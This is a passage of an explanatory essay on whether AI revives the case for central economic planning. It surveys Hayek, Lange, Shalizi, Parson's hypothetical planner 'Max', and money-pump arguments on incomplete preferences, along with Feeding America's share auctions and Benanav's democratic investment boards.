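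One part of Hayek's case doesn't depend on the limits of computers. As Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) explains, economists showed in the 1970s and 1980s that competitive markets need less information from each participant than other systems do. A buyer has to know only the prices and what they want. But this is a weak argument against Lange, because his board would also announce prices and see how people responded.

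A more serious objection is that some of the information doesn't exist until people compete. Suppose a tailor finds a way to cut coats from less cloth only because a rival has started to undercut her. The year before, she could not have told a planner how little cloth a coat needs, however honest she was. For this reason, Boettke and Candela (2023) argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that computing power can't replace competition. Their argument shows that an economy needs people who try things and can fail, but not that these people must be private owners. Shalizi, who calls himself a market socialist, thinks publicly owned firms or co-operatives could compete too.

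In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli (2024) finds that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle. Dapprich and Greenwood's *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* also rejects the Austrian view that advances in computing make no difference.

AI may at least change how much of this knowledge stays local. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a head office and two managers, who might each run a café. If only the managers can use what they know about their neighbourhoods, the business does better when they own the cafés, because they then gain more from learning what customers like. If AI can pass that knowledge to head office, the advantages of coordination can outweigh this stronger incentive to learn. Let λ be the factor by which the value of a manager's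 extra effort rises when head office controls both cafés instead of one, and let α be the share of that effort's value that the manager could achieve without head office. Central ownership is certain to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. To meet this condition, coordination has to add more than 30% to the value of the effort when α = 0.1, and more than 150% when α = 0.5.

This is a reason to expect larger firms, but it is much weaker support for planning a whole economy, because the head office of a café chain maximises profit and gets its prices from markets outside the firm.

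### Who sets the weights

Even with a fast enough computer and perfect data, the planner still has to write down the objective. With 12 million goods in 1,000 places, it needs 12 billion weights, one for each good in each place. An official who set one every second without a break would need about 380 years. Shalizi concludes that planners would have to make up most of the weights or generate them by some arbitrary rule.

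A firm can compare coats with sheets by how much money each brings in. A planner can't use profit this way, since the planner sets the prices that determine the profit. And money is a claim on what other people produce, so it makes no sense for an economy as a whole to maximise its claims on itself.

An AI system could predict what people would choose and fill in many of the weights. That would reduce the work, but people would still disagree, and any rule that combines their rankings is subject to Arrow's theorem.

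Citizens can't realistically vote on whole plans, because nobody can read a plan with 12 billion entries. They could vote on summaries instead, but officials would then have to fill in the details. Suppose the citizens of the small economy vote for 50 items of textiles. The planners could meet that target with 20 coats and 30 sheets, 10 coats and 40 sheets, or 50 sheets, and the vote gives no reason to prefer any of these. In a real economy, officials would also decide which sizes to make and which towns to supply. Shalizi objects that these choices depend on values as much as the choices in the summary do. A dictator couldn't read the whole plan either, and would also have to delegate the details.

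Even a plan that everybody supported would be partly a guess about what people will want once they have it. Shalizi therefore thinks that any plan needs constant corrections from users, and that nobody has proposed a source as rich and easy to use as seeing what sells. He quotes Leon Trotsky, an opponent of capitalism, in support. Other socialists, such as the historian Aaron Benanav, would rather plan without a single objective.

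Shalizi has no proof that these problems are insoluble. In *Planned Economies* (2021) he also distinguishes planning a whole economy from planning within one, and regards the latter as unavoidable. Firms plan all the time, and governments have to plan roads, dams and power grids. These plans cover fewer goods, and a firm's plan has profit as its objective.

### Parson's thought experiment

In *Max*, Parson (2020) imagines an AI system, also called Max, that can carry out any calculation needed to run an economy. Parson doesn't assume that Max has all the data, and compares three ways it could work.

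Quantity Max sets what each firm will receive and must produce, as Soviet planners did. The amounts always match, but human managers still have some discretion, as well as information that Max lacks. They can lower quality, take some of the materials for themselves or mistreat their workers. Parson rejects this version because better computers wouldn't remove these opportunities.

Price Max sets every price and lets firms decide how to respond. Managers can keep part of what they earn, so they have a reason to find cheaper inputs and improve their products. But Price Max needs an enormous amount of data to calculate prices that a market would have produced anyway.

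Parson prefers Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm others. Buyers and sellers agree on a price, and Max then adds a tax or subsidy. Suppose a coat costs £40 to make, a buyer would pay up to £45 for it, and the dye does £6 of damage to a river. The sale would make the buyer and seller together £5 better off and everyone else £6 worse off. With a £6 tax, no price suits both sides, so the sale doesn't happen. Max would also remove the extra profits that firms make from market power.

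All three versions leave people free to choose what they consume. Parson dislikes being told what to consume and observes that people who try to tell him often get his preferences wrong. He also thinks these choices are too close to basic liberty to give up. Max needs people to choose freely too, because their choices may be its only way of learning what they want. Parson rejects compulsory jobs on grounds of liberty as well. Price Max would set wages, while Pigovian Max would normally leave them to bargaining. Parson assumes that people without work have an acceptable income, which would make it easier to refuse a bad job.

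If Max only corrects market failures, Parson thinks it might manage without an explicit social welfare function. But Max could do much more. Suppose a seller would accept £30 for a coat and a buyer would pay £45. Max could tax away £5 of the £15 difference without preventing the sale, or set the price in favour of whichever of them is poorer. It would then need to know how much one person's gain matters compared with another's.

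For individual welfare, Parson doesn't want Max to rely on purchases alone, because people buy things that harm them and regret some of their choices. He suggests that each person could have an AI assistant that learns what they value on reflection and passes on only what Max needs. Max would then add up everyone's welfare, and a legislature or a jury of citizens would set four parameters:

- how much extra weight the worse-off get
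- how much the future counts compared with the present
- how cautious to be about uncertain outcomes
- how much material consumption counts compared with other things, such as the environment

Parson suggests that this could make the welfare function easier to specify than people assume, though he advises scepticism about his own optimism. Some scepticism is justified, because the four parameters don't determine how the assistants put Ana's and Ben's welfare on the same scale, or whether damp homes should count for less once tenants have got used to them. Voting on four numbers also means voting on a summary of the kind that Shalizi criticises. His criticism applies less to Pigovian Max than to a Soviet planner, because buyers and sellers determine most prices, but officials would still have to put a value on every harm that Max corrects.

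Parson worries most that somebody will capture the objective. Even slight influence over Max's decisions could make a person enormously rich, and they could hide that influence in the many technical steps between the four parameters and an actual price. He also worries about where Max's corrections would stop. A tax on firms that make their workers miserable might seem reasonable, but the same system could tax people for being grumpy or for belonging to an unpopular religion.

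### The debate since 2023

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023; also published in Diplomatic Courier as *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, 2023) argues that AI has mostly not made Hayek's argument obsolete. He doubts that AI could gather and process everything that markets do, and thinks that the concentration of power would be dangerous even if it could. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information, Acemoglu argues, and used it to take as much grain as possible. A better model of the economy would not have helped the victims, because their welfare was not Stalin's objective.

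Acemoglu's other concern is that large AI companies are themselves centralising information, and he recommends regulation to keep it dispersed.

Martin Sandbu was more hopeful about planning in the *Financial Times* in August 2026. In the extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he suggests that AI could serve a socialist planned economy, which was never realistic in the twentieth century. AI might collect prices from huge numbers of transactions, or even do without prices by predicting what each person needs and how much that would cost to produce.

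Critics replied within weeks. In *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* (Streetwise Professor), the economist Craig Pirrong points out that if AI allocates the resources, the transactions it was supposed to learn from will never take place. This is a strong objection to replacing markets altogether, but a weaker one to Pigovian Max, which keeps the transactions and adjusts their prices.

Pirrong also describes a partial success for planning. In much of the United States, generators submit offers to supply electricity for each place and period, sometimes as short as five minutes, and buyers submit bids. An operator uses an optimisation program to determine from these which power stations run. The resulting local prices are essentially Kantorovich's shadow prices. But this planner deals with a single product and takes its weights from the bids.

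Innovation is harder to plan. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a column from the Dutch pension investor APG, uses the example of the iPhone, which consumers were not asking for in 2006. An AI planner could run experiments too, but somebody would have to decide which ideas to fund and when to give up on them. In a market, many investors and firms make those decisions separately, so one can back an idea that all the others have turned down.

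Valentin Boboc of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, cites an estimate that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion people means solving 480 trillion equations, which would take a leading supercomputer 10.5 quintillion years. The estimate assumes the planner chooses everything each person buys. Lange and Parson both leave those choices to consumers, so the estimate doesn't apply to their proposals.

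Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, argue that a planner would have to model the relevant thoughts of everyone in the economy in real time, as well as the behaviour of every other AI system. No market meets that standard, since markets often waste resources and misjudge demand, and a planner would only have to do better than markets do. Robson and Tosi are more persuasive when they argue that knowing people's basic needs isn't enough. Everyone needs water, but a planner can't tell how much to supply for each use without knowing what people would give up for it. They also count Acemoglu among the supporters of AI planning, although his 2023 article argues against it.

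Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for planning within firms and governments, but not for replacing markets. Zou lists problems that remain, including people misreporting what they know, gaming of targets, surveillance and the choice of an objective function. Karadimas (2023), in *The Epistemic Impossibility of Economic Calculation*, connects the choice of objective to Hayek's argument, observing that people's preferences don't always follow standard measures such as the QALY. On this view, a planner could have excellent data on everyone's health and still not know what a treatment is worth to a particular patient.

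Some on the left argue that the contest is no longer about calculation. According to STICERD's announcement of *Socialism after AI* (2026), a lecture by the writer Evgeny Morozov, it moved long ago to creativity and experimentation. Socialists who accept this would have to show that their institutions can produce new ideas as well as allocate existing goods.

### The objective inside a market

Supporters of planning can reply that markets have an objective too, though nobody wrote it down. Suppose two people have £10 and £40 to spend on ten loaves of bread. If they spend it all, each loaf costs £5, so the poorer person gets two loaves and the richer person gets eight. Suppose also that each person's utility is the logarithm of the number of loaves they have. A planner who gave their utilities equal weight would give them five loaves each. To reach the market's result, the planner would have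 to give the richer person's utility four times the weight of the poorer person's.

The economist Takashi Negishi proved a general version of this in 1960. Under standard assumptions, a competitive market leads to the allocation a planner would choose by maximising a weighted sum of utilities. People to whom an extra pound matters less, usually the rich, get larger weights.

Shalizi argues forcefully that people can express their needs in a market only as far as their money allows, so a rich person's whim can outweigh a poor person's hunger. In extreme cases, people starve because others will pay more for the food. He regards allocating goods by ability to pay as a choice of values, just as much as setting a planner's objective is.

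Pigovian Max could have the same bias. If it measures the harm from smoke by what residents would pay to avoid it, a factory will pay less tax for polluting a poor neighbourhood than a rich one, even if the residents suffer equally. Max can correct this only by deciding how much a pound matters to different people. That goes beyond its narrow role, which was supposed to make a welfare function unnecessary.

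Shalizi blames the combination of markets and great inequality, not exchange itself, and thinks markets would work much better if people had roughly similar amounts to spend. Taxes and benefits can change whose wants count without requiring anyone to set 12 billion weights. A government still has to judge how much to redistribute, and Shalizi doubts it would be easy to get both markets and equality through politics.

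## Allocating without a single measure of welfare

If nobody can set 12 billion weights well, a planner may prefer to allocate without any. Defenders of a single measure reply that an allocator whose choices are consistent already acts as if it were maximising some number. An allocator whose choices are inconsistent can end up spending money without gaining anything.

The residents' voting cycle shows how this could happen. Repair beats Move, Move beats Rebuild and Rebuild beats Repair. Suppose the council always follows the majority and holds a contract for Repair. A developer offers to swap it for Rebuild, and the council agrees. It then swaps Rebuild for Move. Finally, the developer offers Repair again for a fee of £1,000, which is too small to change anyone's vote. The council pays, and this series of trades, which philosophers call a money pump, has left it with the contract it started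 with and £1,000 less.

A council that looks ahead can avoid this one. It knows that if it held Move it would pay to get Repair back, so accepting Move means ending up with Repair minus the fee. A majority prefers Rebuild to that, so the council stops at Rebuild and loses nothing. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), respond with a pump that works on people who look ahead. In the housing case, the developer would make up to three offers:

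1. The council can have Repair now for £1,000, or wait.
2. If it waits, it can have Move for nothing, or wait again.
3. If it waits again, it can have either Rebuild or Repair for nothing.

The council reasons backwards from the third stage, where it would choose Rebuild. It prefers Move to Rebuild, so it would take Move at the second stage. It prefers Repair to Move even with the fee, so it pays £1,000 for Repair now, although it could have had it for nothing by waiting. The choice supported by this reasoning at each stage would end the sequence, so the council never has to predict how it would behave after making a mistake.

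In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson defends each axiom of expected utility theory in this way. The arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence use full money pumps, while the argument for continuity uses something just short of one. If all these arguments succeed, a rational allocator must maximise the expected value of something.

But that something need not be welfare. A council that always chose the plan whose name came first in the alphabet would be consistent, and no developer could use it as a money pump, but it would choose Leave every time and the estate would stay damp. The argument gives a planner reason to avoid cycles, but not to think that any particular score measures how well people's lives go.

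### Whether gaps in a ranking are costly

Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit than cyclic ones. The would-be emigrant prefers a job abroad paying an extra £100 a year to the same job without the extra, but can't rank either against staying. If the emigrant gave up the better-paid offer to stay, and then gave up staying for the lower-paid job abroad, they would lose £100 a year. But the emigrant's preferences would only permit these swaps, whereas the council in the cycle preferred each new contract to the one it held.

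The critic needs a further premise to turn this into a case against incompleteness. One possibility is that when neither of two options is better, a rational person may take either, whatever they have turned down before. The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejected this premise in 2023 and suggested the simple safeguard of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, an emigrant who has given up the better-paid job may stay but may not take the ordinary job.

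Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a formal rule of this kind and distinguishes three standards. Someone is unexploitable if their preferences never force them into a sure loss, invulnerable if they avoid sequences of choices that foreseeably leave them worse off, and opportunist if they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The emigrant is unexploitable without a rule but needs one to be invulnerable. Petersen proposes choosing among whole plans and ruling out any plan that is worse than one that was available earlier.

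Gustafsson objects to such rules because they make a choice depend on options that no longer exist. Two people could face the same decision between staying and the ordinary job, with the same preferences, and the rule would forbid only one of them to take the job. This is odd, but it seems less serious than losing £100 a year. Public bodies also let the past affect their decisions when they keep promises or give a second tenant a turn. A council that keeps minutes could follow Thornley's rule quite easily, though newly elected councillors might not feel bound by the old minutes.

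The rule may also gradually remove the gaps it was meant to protect. If the emigrant turns down £100 more, then £500 more, then £1,000 more, the rule forbids any job worse than the last one refused. To an observer, the emigrant now seems to rank staying above all of them. One reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that the same narrowing happens under Petersen's version, but all at the start, when the person settles on a plan.

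Gaps in a group's joint ranking can also make it miss gains that all its members would like. Suppose a housing officer and a community officer must both approve any change. One of two offers will arrive, with equal probability. The first adds 4 to housing and takes 1 from company, and the second does the reverse. If they wait for the offer, the officer whose good would fall will veto it. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each expects a gain of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that such parties have a reason to commit in advance, and that doing so tends to complete their joint ranking. The officers' deal already implies that 4 points of one good are worth more than 1 point of the other.

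Risk creates a puzzle even for one person. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes contains Repair and which contains Move, and that the council can't rank these plans. Someone then adds £100 for the residents to the first envelope. The first envelope now offers the same chance of each plan as the second, plus £100, so it seems clearly better. But however the coin landed, the council would be comparing one plan plus £100 with the other plan, and it can't rank those. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the council should judge the envelopes by the chances they offer and take the first.

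A planner can leave some options unranked and still avoid a sure loss, but only by keeping track of the options already refused, and sometimes also by making deals in advance that fill in part of the ranking.

### Choosing when nothing is best

Sen distinguishes optimal options from maximal ones, which are the same when the ranking is complete. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. Suppose the council thinks that Repair and Move are both better than Leave, but can't rank them against each other. Neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other, but both are maximal, because no option is better than either. The council can therefore maximise, in Sen's sense, by choosing either one.

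Sen illustrates this with Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Either haystack would have been a maximal choice, and starving was worse than both. A council that puts off its decision until it finds the optimal plan makes the same mistake, because in the meantime it has chosen Leave. Cycles are a more serious problem, because when each of three plans loses to another, none is maximal.

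Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, agrees that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, but proposes a rule slightly stricter than maximising and less strict than optimising. Like maximising, it excludes any option that another beats, and it also excludes any option that is only as good as a beaten one.

The range of weights that Sen accepts in place of an exact one can shorten the list of maximal options. Suppose the council adds two plans to Repair and Move. Under Common room it would leave the flats damp but open a place to eat, and under Nearby it would move everyone to slightly better flats ten minutes apart. Each plan has a score for housing and one for company:

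| | Housing | Company | Total if housing has weight 0.4 | Total if housing has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common room | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Repair | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Nearby | 6 | 7 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Move | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

No plan is better than another on both scores, so without weights the council can't reject any of them. Suppose the residents agree only that housing should have a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, with company getting the rest. Each plan's total changes linearly with the weight, so the council needs to check only the two ends of the range. Nearby beats Common room and Repair at both ends, and therefore throughout, so the council can reject those two of the four plans without agreement on an exact weight.

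The range doesn't determine whether Nearby or Move is better, because Nearby is ahead when housing has a weight below 0.5 and Move is ahead when the weight is higher. Taking the middle of the range doesn't help, because the two plans tie there. If the residents can agree only that the weight lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the method can't rank any pair of plans. Setting the ends of the range is also a value judgement, though usually one that more people can accept than an exact figure.

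When even a range is too contentious, officials can publish the separate scores without combining them. A United Nations expert group on measuring progress beyond GDP did roughly this. According to UNU-CPR, a policy research centre at the United Nations University, the group drew half of its indicators from the Sustainable Development Goals and the rest from existing statistical frameworks, but couldn't agree on a headline figure that combined them. In its report, the group called the choice of a headline figure inherently political and recommended that a specialised scientific committee start developing one in 2027. A government dividing a budget before then will have to weigh the indicators itself.

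### Bidding for food with artificial money

Feeding America, a network of more than 200 American food banks, distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year. Until 2005 it treated every pound alike. The central office estimated each food bank's need from the number of poor people in its area, and queued them by how much they had received relative to that need. It offered the next truckload to the food bank at the front, which had a few hours to accept or refuse.

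The office didn't know what each food bank was already getting from local donors, so when Idaho's turn came, it could offer potatoes to a food bank there that already had plenty. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design a replacement, has described how the network moved to a market. John Arnold, a food-bank director in the design group, warned the economists that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets.

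Under the new system, each food bank gets an income in an artificial currency called shares, with more going to those that serve more poor people. Food banks bid their shares for truckloads of food in sealed auctions held twice a day, and the highest bid wins. The office then redistributes the spent shares among all the food banks, using the same measure of need. Food banks can save shares, and small ones can borrow them without interest. Bids can also be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking food that nobody wants.

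Suppose two food banks serve equally many poor people and start with 100 shares each. The first has plenty of potatoes and wants cereal, so it bids 90 for a load of cereal and nothing for a load of potatoes. The second bids 50 for the cereal and 40 for the potatoes. The first gets the cereal and the second gets the potatoes. The office returns the 130 shares they spent, 65 to each. The first food bank now has 75 shares and the second has 125, so the second can outbid the first for the next load of cereal.

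Prendergast found that food banks chose very different food from what they had been receiving. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little nutritional loss. He estimated that the change in who got which food raised its value by 21%, or about $115 million a year. This is strong evidence that the queue had misallocated food. But the estimate reflects the food's value to the managers who bid for it, which may differ from its value to the people who ate it.

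This system uses the dispersed knowledge that Hayek thought only prices could bring together, so nobody at the centre has to decide how many potatoes are worth a box of cereal. It also avoids much of the usual bias towards the rich, because a food bank's income in shares depends on how many poor people it serves, and it can spend them only on food.

Somebody still has to decide how many shares each food bank gets. The formula for allocating shares determines whether a poor person in a remote county, where transport is expensive, counts for as much as one in a city. The main value judgement is therefore now made in setting budgets rather than in allocating food. This is an improvement because the office can set the roughly 200 budgets by a rule that everyone can inspect and dispute. The food bank managers make the remaining judgements when they decide whether their clients need protein more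 than vegetables.

Bidding with shares suits food because truckloads arrive every day and each goes to one buyer. A food bank that is outbid for cereal today has more shares left to bid tomorrow. But if Cai loses the vote on Move, saved shares won't bring the neighbours back. Bidding also works badly for things that people have to share, such as a power grid or clean air, because each bidder would gain by leaving the bidding to others.

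### An economy that votes on projects

Benanav (2025), in *Más allá del capitalismo—2*, the Spanish version of a *New Left Review* essay, proposes institutions for making shared choices of this kind across a whole economy. He argues that good work, housing and ecological balance have no common measure. Citing Sen's distinction between the optimal and the maximal, he argues that a planner can reject a project that costs more than another and delivers less in every respect, but no algorithm can choose among the projects that remain. He wants elected bodies to make that choice.

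His economy keeps markets but has two digital currencies. People receive credits from a basic income and from work, and spend them on consumer goods. Firms use points to pay for labour, land and supplies. A firm that sells to consumers receives points in proportion to what they spend on its products, while a clinic or school receives points according to how many people it serves. Nobody can exchange one currency for the other, and unspent points expire, so a firm gains nothing by cutting costs to build a surplus. It can spend its budget on safer work or longer-lasting products instead.

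Firms can't pay for expansion out of their operating budgets either. They have to apply to an Investment Board, an elected body for their sector that includes workers, users and community representatives. Technical experts also take part, perhaps without a vote. Benanav (2025), in *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function*, imagines about twenty boards. The value judgements are spread across several stages:

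| Decision | How people make it |
|---|---|
| How to divide all points between public services, consumer goods, associations, administration and investment | Democratic vote, for example 25%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 15% |
| How to divide investment between sectors | Survey, negotiation or political process |
| Which projects to consider | Firms submit proposals, often with other groups |
| Which projects to fund | Board members vote, within a fixed budget |
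| Which projects to block | Board members can start a veto process |

Temporary committees handle large changes that cut across sectors, such as a four-day week, by subsidising suitable projects. Everyone also gets an equal allowance of "free points" to give to artistic, political or scientific associations, which don't have to justify their work to a board.

Board members don't need to agree on weights, or even on reasons. One might support insulating old flats to cut emissions and another to help tenants with asthma. This is an important advantage over any method that requires agreement on values first. But the results can depend on how firms package their proposals. Suppose a housing board has 100 million points, and new flats costing 60 million get eight votes, damp repairs costing 50 million get seven, and gardens costing 40 million get five. If the board considers projects in order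 of votes and funds each one that fits the remaining budget, it approves the flats and the gardens, although the repairs got more votes than the gardens. If the firm proposing the repairs had split them into two stages of 25 million, each with seven votes, the board would have funded the first stage and rejected the gardens.

Benanav wants boards to assemble a coherent set of investments, so members could notice this and vote differently. Someone would still need to draw up the possible sets for them. When proposals are incompatible, he suggests deciding by simple majority, but with three or more proposals this can produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. The veto resembles Nussbaum's thresholds in that benefits elsewhere cannot offset certain harms, except that board members decide case by case which harms qualify.

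Nobody has tried this system. Benanav (2026), in *Beyond capitalism*, suggests introducing it through a series of reforms, each of which would shift power enough to make the next one possible.

### Whether the boards can discover new values

In *Socialism after AI*, Evgeny Morozov objects that values flow in only one direction in Benanav's scheme. Citizens and free associations form priorities, the boards apply them, and firms carry them out. Morozov thinks people also form values by making and using things. Nobody voted in advance on what authorship or teaching should mean once machines could write prose, and people are working that out as they use the machines. A board might succeed in making AI systems fair, private and energy-efficient, and users might still feel that the systems had been designed without them. Morozov would rather have many cities, co-operatives and movements build their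 own AI systems and learn from living with them.

Benanav replies in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that people in his system choose between rival projects, not between values. The practical meaning of "sustainability" or "good work" becomes clear only as boards fund some projects and turn down others. Firms can also experiment without permission. A school could try existing AI tools using its ordinary budget, and would need a board's approval only for something like a new district-wide system. If that system used 20 to 30 million points of a 100-million-point annual education budget, other projects would have to wait. Benanav thinks Morozov never explains who should make that choice.

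He is right that letting many groups experiment doesn't settle which experiments get the expensive computers. His reply also shows that the model has more room for discovery than Morozov allowed in his first essay, because teachers who try a tool can change their minds about what it is for before any board votes.

In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov objects that Benanav repeatedly writes of weighing efficiency, ecology, care and free time against each other, as if the list of priorities were fixed. Benanav also writes that investment decisions reveal which priorities people consider most important, which suggests that the priorities existed before the decisions. Morozov adds that efficiency still dominates in a hidden way. Every firm has to live within a budget and can lose its independence if it persistently fails, so even care has to be registered in the accounts before it counts.

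The complaint about efficiency goes too far. A budget is a constraint, and a firm can meet it without minimising costs. A care home with 100 points could spend 20 of them on longer visits and still balance its books. The complaint about new values is stronger. Benanav says that decisions change values but says little about how, except that people see the results and vote again.

He has since given measurement a smaller role. His 2025 essay described a "Data Matrix" that would track purchases, emissions, working conditions and well-being without combining them into one score. He told Elvander (2026), in *Yes, Let's Talk About the Cookshops of the Future*, that he had dropped the name and now called it a common ledger, which would inform decisions but never determine them. In the same interview he blamed the gaming of targets on financial rewards, as when schools teach to the test. Removing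 those rewards would help, but firms in his proposed system would still need a good reputation with the boards to get future investment, so they would have a reason to make their results look better than they were.

Benanav also contrasts his approach with Sen and Nussbaum's, which he thinks requires people to agree on what to measure, and sometimes on weights, before they can choose. That fairly describes Nussbaum's list, but Sen leaves both the measures and the weights to public discussion and accepts incomplete rankings. Benanav's own procedure also needs a list before the vote, when technical reviewers help to screen out projects that cost more and deliver less. They can't do this without deciding which benefits to compare. Suppose Repair costs 50 million points and scores 4 for housing, while Move costs 40 million and scores 8. If the reviewers don't record company as a benefit, Repair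 looks worse in every respect, and they may discard it before anyone on the board can vote for Cai's evening meals.
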